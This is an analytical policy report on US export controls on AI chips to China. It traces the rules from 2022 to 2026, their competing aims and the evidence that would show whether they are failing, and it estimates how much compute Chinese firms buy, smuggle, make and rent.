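# What Evidence Would Show That Compute Export Controls Are Failing

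## What the US chip controls are and what they were meant to achieve

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before they ship certain chips, or the machines that make them, to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. BIS issued the first set in October 2022. It has since tightened the rules, relaxed some of them, and left one large rule unenforced for a year and a half before repealing most of it.

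Whether the controls are failing at a given time depends on what they forbid and what the government wants them to achieve, and both have changed since 2022.

### How chips become AI ability

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and combines them with the parameters through an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. AI chips, whose best-known designer is the American company Nvidia, perform many of these operations at once. The computing power they supply is usually called compute.

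AI developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. In training, they feed a model large amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust its parameters to improve its outputs. More compute allows a larger model, more data or longer training. Before and between training runs, researchers do many smaller experiments to find better designs and methods, and a team with few chips can try fewer ideas. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

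Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, uses the same division in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which estimates how much compute leading developers devote to research, training and inference. The group keeps those estimates separate from its figures on who owns the chips, because a company may rent the chips it uses.

A developer short of chips can still produce an impressive model by using most of them for one big training run, but it then has to run fewer experiments or offer users a slow, rationed service. An impressive model is therefore weak evidence that the shortage has ended.

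### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips vary widely in power, so analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) that a chip can perform by the H100's figure. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* rates the Ascend 910B, a chip from the Chinese company Huawei, at a third of the H100's computational performance. On that rating, 30,000 of them would count as about 10,000 H100e.

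The unit's main flaw is that it measures arithmetic speed and ignores memory. A model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can calculate. The maximum rate at which it can move data to and from memory is its memory bandwidth. When a chip serves many users together, it can use each fetch for all of them, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. With only a few users, the arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, and faster arithmetic does not help. This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory placed beside the processor.

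Counting chips in H100e can understate the inference performance of the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cite an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the newer H200 (Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but six HBM stacks of a more advanced type instead of five. An H200 therefore counts as one H100e and an H20 as about a sixth. Yet ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives the H20 a peak output 20% higher than the H100's, in tokens per second, and a 25% shorter wait between tokens when the chip handles few requests at once. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 in running language models. A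 stock of 600,000 H20s would count as roughly 100,000 H100e, but for some kinds of inference it would do the work of more than 600,000 H100s.

The gap between the two ways of counting is growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that adds memory and the links between chips to arithmetic speed. Epoch found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6-fold. H100e is still the usual unit, and a reasonable first guide to training capacity. It can be very inaccurate for inference, especially in China, where the H20 was for a time the best chip Nvidia could legally sell.

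### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First chip and chipmaking rules | Sellers need a licence to send listed AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools to China |
| October 2023 | Revised chip rule, in force from 17 November | New limits, more countries, and coverage of Chinese-owned firms abroad |
| January 2025 | Diffusion Framework | Worldwide licence system with caps for about 120 countries |
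| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Nvidia's H20 sales to China stop |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement of the Diffusion Framework | BIS drops the new worldwide requirements in practice |
| July 2025 | H20 reversal | The government promises licences for the H20 |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 rule | Case-by-case review in place of near-automatic refusal, with a volume cap and testing |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad | BIS confirms that the 2023 requirement still applies to them |

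*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (BIS, 2022) announced the October 2022 controls, which had two parts. The first restricted advanced chips and anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer. The second targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It restricted tools for factories that produce logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or advanced memory, and limited the help Americans could give those factories. Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant makes an exceptional case.

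A year later BIS (2023) simplified the chip limits and extended the licence requirement to more countries, to make it harder to route chips through third parties. The rule now covered companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent, wherever they operated. BIS also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need special permission to receive US technology, so that foreign factories would need a licence to make chips for them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). Nvidia responded by designing the H20 to fall just within the new limits. Those limits restricted arithmetic performance but not memory, so a chip that was weak by the official measure could still be strong for inference.

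The Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, went much further. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three tiers: no chips for adversaries such as China and Russia, caps for about 120 countries, and an exemption for 18 allies. BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, as that period ran out, the Trump administration's BIS announced it would not enforce the new requirements.

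Within about three months, the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then promised to license them. In an April 2025 securities filing, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the government now required a licence for the chip for the indefinite future. The government cited the risk that buyers might use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters) reported that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences (Fortune, 2025). On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August, Nvidia reported that some Chinese customers had received licences but that it had shipped nothing under them. A plan for the government to take 15% of the proceeds had not become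 a regulation by then either (Fortune, 2025). Comparisons between the dates of rules and the dates of Chinese models need to allow for such delays.

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to China, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) recounts. The details came in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January. It covers chips below two ceilings. One is a score of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The other is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, so memory now counts in the official measure as well. For such chips BIS weighs each application on its merits, provided that the exporter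 meets a list of conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Because the chips enter the country for this purpose, they also incur a 25% tariff.
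- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places.

On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that its 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied to the most powerful class of chips. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the requirement for those chips had moved into the Diffusion Framework's new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that framework, exporters could not tell whether the older obligation had lapsed with it. After the guidance, Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, advised exporters to trace who ultimately owns each customer. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap a "HUGE problem" in remarks reported by Reuters, and he thought Chinese companies had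 used it to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, "very likely at scale". The guidance did not require data centres to switch such chips off. The status of those purchases also remains open to dispute, because they were unlicensed sales under BIS's reading, while a buyer could describe them as lawful at the time.

A BIS rule in force from 19 November 2026 closed another route, renting chips in data centres abroad, and repealed most of the Diffusion Framework (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

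### The stated aims

The oldest aim is to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, said in the October 2022 announcement that his "north star" was to stop China's military, intelligence and security services from acquiring sensitive technologies with military uses. The controls also cover civilian buyers, since banning sales to the military alone would achieve little if it could use models trained by civilian companies. In the 2023 rule, BIS said that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks such models to surpass the United States and its allies militarily.

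Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out a broader aim three weeks before the first rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead", but that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". BIS adopted this phrase at a public briefing on 13 October 2022, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Sullivan was speaking of a lead in chips, but much of the later argument concerns a lead in AI models, which does not necessarily grow or shrink with the lead in chips.

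The 2026 rule sets a less demanding standard than Sullivan's. BIS still cites the need to maintain technological superiority, but it says the H200 conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. The controls could meet this standard even if the American lead shrank, although they would then fail Sullivan's.

Sullivan also said that controls could "impose costs on adversaries" and over time weaken them on the battlefield. His example was Russia, which he said Western restrictions had reduced to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. Another aim often attributed to the controls, delaying China while the United States moves ahead, is not in Sullivan's speech. In the 2023 rule, BIS made a narrower argument about time. It justified acting quickly by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile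 equipment. Tang and Tran treat slowing China's progress as one of several possible objectives, along with capping its abilities and shaping the conditions in which it develops, and they consider the choice among them unresolved.

The aim most closely associated with the Trump administration is instead to keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips, so that their engineers keep building on American technology and Huawei has fewer customers. Tang and Tran call continued Chinese use of US-designed chips the "ostensible long-term goal" of the H200 decision. BIS does not give that reason in the preamble to the rule. Its closest public statement is a commitment, in the announcement of the November 2026 rule, to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" (BIS (2026)), which does not mention Chinese dependence. The documentary evidence for this aim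 is therefore weaker than for the military aim or the aim of a large lead.

### One purchase under two aims

Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 rule allows Chinese companies to buy just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese factories to make that year.

Under Sullivan's standard, this is failure, because Chinese developers would have far more compute than their own industry could supply and the American lead would shrink. IFP made a similar projection for the B30A, a chip that Nvidia proposed for China. It found that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much with B30A sales. The projection is for a different chip, but it shows how strongly the ratio can depend on a single licensing decision.

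If the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, the same million chips are a success, since each one goes to a customer who might otherwise have bought from Huawei. A Chinese refusal to buy would then count as a failure, though it would be a success if the aim were the largest possible American lead. The Chinese government has reportedly approved some imports only on condition that firms also buy domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and has warned companies against foreign chips they do not strictly need. Tang and Tran, writing in February 2026, expected a mixed outcome that serves neither aim well, in which China uses the H200 as a stopgap while its own production grows. They based this prediction on Beijing's import policy only weeks after the rule took effect, before there were sales figures to test it.

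## Which observations could count against the controls

If the United States wants a large lead in AI, its chip controls have to work through a chain of effects, and any step can fail. The rules forbid certain sales, so fewer chips reach Chinese developers. With less compute, those developers train weaker models or serve fewer users, and China gains less military and economic advantage from AI. If the aim is instead to keep China dependent on American chips, the controls have to be judged by different evidence, such as how many Chinese developers still build on Nvidia's software, because that aim succeeds only if the chips reach China.

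### How the chain can break

Enforcement fails when forbidden chips reach China. Smuggling is the familiar route, but in one of the biggest cases the supplier was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. It produced about three million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei, which had ordered them through a proxy company. According to *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, those dies gave China about as much computing power as a million H100s. Estimates of smuggling at the time were in the tens of thousands of chips.

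The controls are badly designed if China can get enough compute without breaking them. The October 2022 rule covered chips that exchange data with one another at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed this link to 400 and 300 gigabytes per second on two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and sold them legally until the 2023 revision. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, classes these chips as "legal circumvention", as distinct from "illegal evasion". Data centres abroad were another legal route. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) pointed out that Alibaba could fill a data centre in Indonesia with H100s and train models on them without breaking the law as it then stood. The controls on chipmaking tools also had a gap. American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced factories,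 but other countries' toolmakers had to withdraw only those with US passports (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025).

The theory behind the controls fails if the rules keep chips out and Chinese AI still advances just as fast because ability depends less on compute than the policy assumes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) blames leaky enforcement for part of the trouble but considers this the more serious problem. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models caused a fall in American technology shares in January 2025. Goujon and colleagues disagree, arguing that efficiency complements compute because developers elsewhere adopt the same methods and use the compute they save for bigger models. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, sees the theory failing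 at a later stage, when models are put to use. Open models take less compute to run, so Chinese manufacturers can use them and collect valuable industrial data with less and less need for the best chips.

Each kind of failure calls for a different response. Inspectors and penalties help against smuggling, and a better-drafted rule can close a legal route, but neither helps if the theory behind the controls is wrong. The same event can also fit more than one kind of failure. Chatham House treats DeepSeek's success as a failure of theory, while RAND attributes it to the H800, which would make it a failure of design. An analyst choosing between these explanations needs to know which chips DeepSeek used and how many, not just how good its models are.

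The controls could also fail with every link intact, if they do more harm than good. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling defined such controls as a way to reduce another country's military strength enough to "warrant any costs" to the country that imposes them. The US diplomat Darrow Merton cites this definition in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* and gives satellites as a warning. After a 1999 law restricted satellite exports, European competitors gained, and the American share of the commercial market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Some of the fall may have had other causes, since those figures start four years before the law.

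### What makes an indicator testable

A useful indicator needs a quantity to measure, a threshold that would count as failure, a date on which to check, and a comparison with what would have happened under weaker controls or none. "China is catching up" is hard to refute because it includes no amount or deadline. The comparison is the hardest part, and researchers have to estimate it statistically.

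Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, comes close to this standard. It forecasts that the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms will reach 12 in 2027 if Washington strictly enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies, the forecast ratio peaks at 7 that year. A measured ratio much nearer 7 than 12 would suggest that strict enforcement had not happened or had not worked.

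By 2030 the forecasts overlap. Under strict enforcement, the ratio is 17 if China's own chip production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast. Under the looser policy, it is 5 with slow growth and 3 with fast growth. Analysts could infer almost nothing about enforcement from a ratio of 5 in 2030 unless they also had a good count of Chinese-made chips.

### Evidence that separates the hypotheses

An observation counts against the controls only if it is more likely when they are failing than when they are working. Jack Zlotnick explained this rule to fellow CIA analysts in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst starts with the odds of one hypothesis against another, P, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more likely the new evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. This gives the revised odds, R = P × L. In Zlotnick's example,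 troops are twice as likely to move to a border if war is imminent, so L is 2 and seeing them move doubles the odds of war. Even dramatic evidence leaves the odds unchanged if L is 1.

The chip controls bind if they leave Chinese developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have, and fail if they don't. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of at least one Chinese developer matching the best American model within three months is 90% if the controls fail and 60% if they bind. The likelihood ratio, L, for a match is then 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, so an analyst who began at even odds would end at a 60% probability of failure. If no Chinese developer managed a match, L would be 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25, and the probability of failure would drop to 20%. With these numbers, a match is weak evidence of failure, while a continuing lag is fairly strong evidence that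 the controls bind.

The controls could still be working even if the chance of a match is 60%, because a country short of chips can concentrate them on one project. Even American companies, according to RAND, spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models. The RAND commentary, first published in ChinaTalk in April 2025, also forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, so the argument predates the match.

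A second observation can add much more. Suppose that Chinese firms meet demand at home and abroad without rationing their services, and that the chance of this is 50% if the controls fail and 10% if they bind (again, invented figures). L is 5, so the odds of failure rise from 1.5 to 1 to 7.5 to 1, a probability of about 88%. This assumes that the two observations are independent, which they probably are not. If the controls bind, a firm that has used its scarce chips to train a top model has fewer left to serve users, so the chance of plentiful service after a match might be only 5%. L would then be 10 and the final probability about 94%. Evidence about training and deployment is therefore most useful when both concern the same firm at the same time.

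A lag can also have causes other than the controls. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet chip industry was eight or nine years behind the American one. As Merton recounts, the agency considered export controls only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more. If similar weaknesses would leave Chinese developers behind 30% of the time, rather than the 10% assumed above, even with plenty of chips, L for a continuing lag would be 0.75, and the lag would hardly count as evidence.

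Analysts disagree about whether the near-parity of Chinese and American models counts against the controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its controls, and takes this as evidence against the theory behind them. Anthropic, an American developer that competes with Chinese firms and wants tighter controls, calls the controls "incredibly successful". It attributes the near-parity to Chinese talent, loopholes in the rules, and distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

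Zlotnick describes how such disagreements arise. An analyst who doubts that a large country will invade its neighbour may come to think that it is only applying pressure. Troops at the border then seem about as likely without an invasion as with one, and L falls to roughly 1. Similarly, a supporter who thinks the controls work apart from loopholes and distillation can attribute a strong Chinese model to those two causes. That explanation may be correct, but it needs to rule out some possible observations. If loopholes and distillation account for the near-parity, closing the loopholes and limiting distillation should widen the gap. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could do this through 2027. If both restrictions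 took effect and the gap stayed at two or three months, Anthropic's explanation would look much weaker.

### Criteria that analysts have proposed

Analysts disagree about which link in the chain to measure. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues for compute as the main measure, because the controls restrict chips only as a means to an advantage in AI. Harithas warns that without an agreed measure, analysts count whatever is easy to count and alternately praise and condemn the controls. The paper estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips of all kinds and China 4.6 million.

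Harithas then argues for watching whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to match the American leaders, rather than watching these national totals. Harithas thought China could already assemble a cluster as large as the biggest American one of the time, about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. Keeping pace would become much harder by 2030, when a single leading model might require millions of chips.

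RAND concludes the opposite, that total compute matters more than the best single model, because with about ten times China's compute, the United States can run about ten times as many AI "employees" across its economy. A single huge Chinese cluster would mean that the controls had failed if one breakthrough model is decisive, but it would matter much less if the advantage comes from widespread use.

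Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, looked at China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of the world market for AI infrastructure. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Miller reached a separate verdict on each:

- Controls on tools had severely held back chipmaking. The US Commerce Secretary had testified that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025.
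- Controls on chips had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models, although they might have made the models harder to offer at scale.
- Chinese firms had almost no AI infrastructure abroad. The only example Miller gives is an announced plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted.

Miller uses different comparisons to judge how the controls affected chipmaking and AI models. For chipmaking, Miller compares China's progress with what it would have achieved without the controls, and argues that its leading chipmaker, SMIC, could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. For models, Miller compares Chinese systems with American ones. But Chinese models might have been even better with unrestricted access to chips, so near-parity does not by itself show that the controls had little effect.

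For smuggling, Grunewald and Aird proposed a threshold of more than 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, then the A100 and H100. They called the number somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because OpenAI had, by one estimate, used about 25,000 A100s to train GPT-4, and because they thought a yearly supply of that size could sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for the next five years or so. Smuggling on that scale, if efficient enough, would "partly void" the restrictions. They estimated that hundreds of chips were smuggled in 2023. They gave about a 20% chance that smuggling would pass 25,000 chips in 2025 if Chinese actors tried to smuggle on a large scale and the United States took no new measures.

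They also estimated a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the flow reaching the threshold. That leaves a 30% chance that it would not, so official silence is weak evidence that little smuggling is going on.

Recent estimates are far above the threshold. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs about two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 chips, or almost 190,000 a year if they arrived over four years. The threshold also means less than it did in 2023, when 25,000 chips were enough for a leading developer's main cluster. By 2025, according to RAND, the largest clusters held hundreds of thousands.

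Tang and Tran ask what end state the United States wants and how it should measure success. The objectives they distinguish would need different measures. If the goal is to cap China's abilities, analysts would check whether Chinese models pass a set ceiling by a certain date. If the goal is to slow China down, they would compare its rate of progress with the rate it would have had without controls. If the goal is to shape the conditions of China's development, they would have to track whose chips and software Chinese firms use.

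### Five indicators and their thresholds

Five indicators recur in the debate, and for each there is at least one result that fits both hypotheses.

| Indicator | If the controls bind | If the controls fail | Finding that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lag | The lag grows through 2027 on tests that developers could not train for | Chinese models trail by less than three months throughout 2027 | One Chinese model matches the American best on public tests |
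| Training-run scale | The largest Chinese runs fall further behind the largest American ones | A Chinese developer trains on as much compute as the American leader in 2027 | One very large Chinese run, with little compute left for experiments or users |
| Smuggling | Fewer than 25,000 chips of the two latest Nvidia generations arrive in a year | More than 25,000 arrive in a year | A rise in prosecutions, which could reflect more smuggling or better policing |
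| Efficiency substitution | Chinese developers save compute, but American developers make the same savings and keep their lead | Chinese models match American models of the same date on a tenth of the compute | A cheap Chinese model matches an American model from a year or more earlier |
| Deployment volume | Chinese firms ration services, limit free use or stay small abroad | Chinese firms process at least half as much text as American firms by the end of 2027, with models of similar quality | Idle Chinese data centres, which could reflect plentiful chips or poor management |

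The smuggling threshold comes from Grunewald and Aird, and the training-run threshold adapts Harithas's test of concentrated compute. The other numbers (three months, one tenth and one half) are illustrative and have no source. Three months is close to the lag that Asia Society reported in 2026, so the first row tests whether the present lag would persist under tighter rules. The end of 2027 is a reasonable time to check because the November 2026 rule on remote access needs time to affect models, and because Rhodium Group's first forecasts apply to that year.

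Idle data centres appear in the last column because Miller raises a puzzle about them. Media reports suggest that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, yet DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service in 2025, presumably for lack of compute. Miller suggests that state-owned firms run many of the data centres badly. These firms may also have bought chips for political reasons after the controls made computing capacity look important, though Miller considers the evidence for this weak.

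### Delay, denominators and changing aims

Even a testable indicator can mislead if analysts ignore the delay between acquiring chips and releasing models trained on them. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) notes that DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained a model at the level of GPT-4 for $5.6 million. BIS had banned sales of the H800, the chip used to train it, more than a year earlier. The model was therefore a better test of the 2022 rule, which allowed that chip, than of the 2023 rule, which stopped its sale. Stockpiles cause similar delays. News organisations reported planned restrictions on high-bandwidth memory six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024, which gave Huawei time to stockpile it, according to Goujon and colleagues. Huawei's output in 2025 was thus a poor guide to the strength of those restrictions. Zlotnick notes more generally that evidence stays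 relevant for only a limited time when the hypothesis itself changes. The controls of 2022 and those of December 2026 are different enough that evidence about the earlier controls may be of little use in judging the later ones.

Evidence that the controls are failing can also be explained away by saying that their effects will come later. RAND argues that the controls may have more effect as training clusters grow, since China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to replace 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. This is plausible, but no observation could contradict it without a date by which the effect should appear.

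A share or ratio can also mislead when its denominator changes. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic products will take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. This could mean that Chinese factories are making many more chips, or that fewer foreign chips are arriving. Suppose China makes one million chips a year and imports three million, so the domestic share is 25%. If imports fall to one million, the share doubles to 50%, although domestic production is unchanged and the country gets half as many new chips.

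Ratios between countries have the same weakness. Harithas's totals give the United States about three times as many accelerators as China, but they count weak and strong chips equally. The same paper also gives a thirtyfold American advantage, but that figure compares the Nvidia chips of five American companies with the target for one Chinese programme, a national computing network. Asia Society found that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, but OpenRouter is one marketplace where developers buy access to models, and its figures leave out most use of models through companies' own apps.

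Finally, people sometimes change the aim once they know the result. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, who put the American lead at a couple of years and said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up." By that standard, a lag of two or three months is close to failure. Three months after DeepSeek's success, RAND made its case for total compute and told policymakers to stop trying to prevent temporary parity between models. RAND may be right, but it replaced a standard the policy was about to miss with one it was meeting.

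Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, which criticizes the controls, starts from a report of hundreds of cases in which Chinese military bodies sought restricted Nvidia chips. It then sets these cases aside because it takes the purpose of the controls to be preserving the American lead in technology, and it finds the results hard to defend. But the controls also had a military aim from the start, and the cases are relevant to that aim, although we should expect attempts to buy chips whether or not the controls stop them.

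Another possible aim is to delay China's progress. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can do this but cannot secure lasting American leadership. On that view, the controls could have succeeded even if China reached parity in, say, 2030. Supporters who adopt this aim need to state how long a delay would justify the costs. Otherwise, no date of Chinese parity could count against the controls.

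## Estimates of the computing power Chinese firms buy, make and rent

Public estimates of how much compute Chinese developers have are rough. The fullest is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It adds up the chips that Chinese firms had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home and rented abroad, for a total of about 2.8 million H100e. Most of the data run to about the end of 2025.

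| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented through data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

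The range for the total is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high ones, which assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel out. But the ranges for smuggling and rental could be too narrow, because they depend on the author's guesses about activity that companies try to hide.

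Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, reached nearly the same total by estimating how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two writers compared notes only after finishing, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring, although ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within a factor of ten.

Chinese official figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) puts national capacity at 788 exaflops (788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second) in June 2025. An H100 performs 989 trillion, so this is about 800,000 H100e, while ChinaTalk's three lines for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. Six months of growth would explain part of the gap, and the official count may leave out smuggled chips. A reader of the ChinaTalk article also pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that is also a 16-bit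 figure, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's count.

### China's share with and without rented chips

ChinaTalk compares its total with an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide. For the American part, Tao cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, which would be 14 million H100e. Combining these figures gives a rough comparison:

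| | Without rental | With rental |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available to Chinese firms | 1.8 million H100e | 2.8 million H100e |
| Share of the world total | 9% | 14% |
| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Counting rental therefore cuts the American advantage from nearly eight to one to about five to one. A count by location or ownership leaves out the rented chips, which are outside China and belong to non-Chinese companies. The uncertainty in ChinaTalk's total matters even more than rental does. China would have 9% of the world total at the low end and 24% at the high end.

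The 20 million figure may also leave out Chinese-made chips, because *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes it as covering Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Adding the 904,000 H100e from Chinese companies changes each share by less than one percentage point.

ChinaTalk's count gives a ratio of about 5 at the end of 2025. Rhodium Group forecasts a ratio for 2027 of 12 under strict enforcement and 7 under the looser policy. The two sources may count slightly differently, but together they imply that the American advantage would grow even under the looser policy, because American companies are adding chips so fast.

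China is much closer to the United States in data-centre capacity than in AI chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include data centres that do no AI work, and other published estimates of Chinese capacity differ from one another by a factor of 15. Still, China has over 40% of American data-centre capacity and about 20% of American AI compute, so it seems to be short of chips rather than data centres to put them in.

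### Legal purchases and Beijing's own limits

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimates of legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show roughly how much they sold to China. It estimates that Chinese firms bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls, then 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted those chips. Nvidia then sold them about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, and AMD sold them about 35,000 chips. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share.

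The H20s make up three quarters of these chips but provide only about 224,000 H100e, just under half of the total. But if the H20 is indeed 20% faster than the H100 at inference, these H20s could do the inference work of about 1.8 million H100s.

The line contains no H200s, whose sale President Trump had allowed in December 2025. That month, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, examined what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. Since an H200 counts as one H100e, those sales alone would have exceeded the total in ChinaTalk's ledger. McGuire estimated that China's own factories could not make that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance had split the chips equally and each had put its 750,000 in a single data centre, each of those data centres would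 have been about three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

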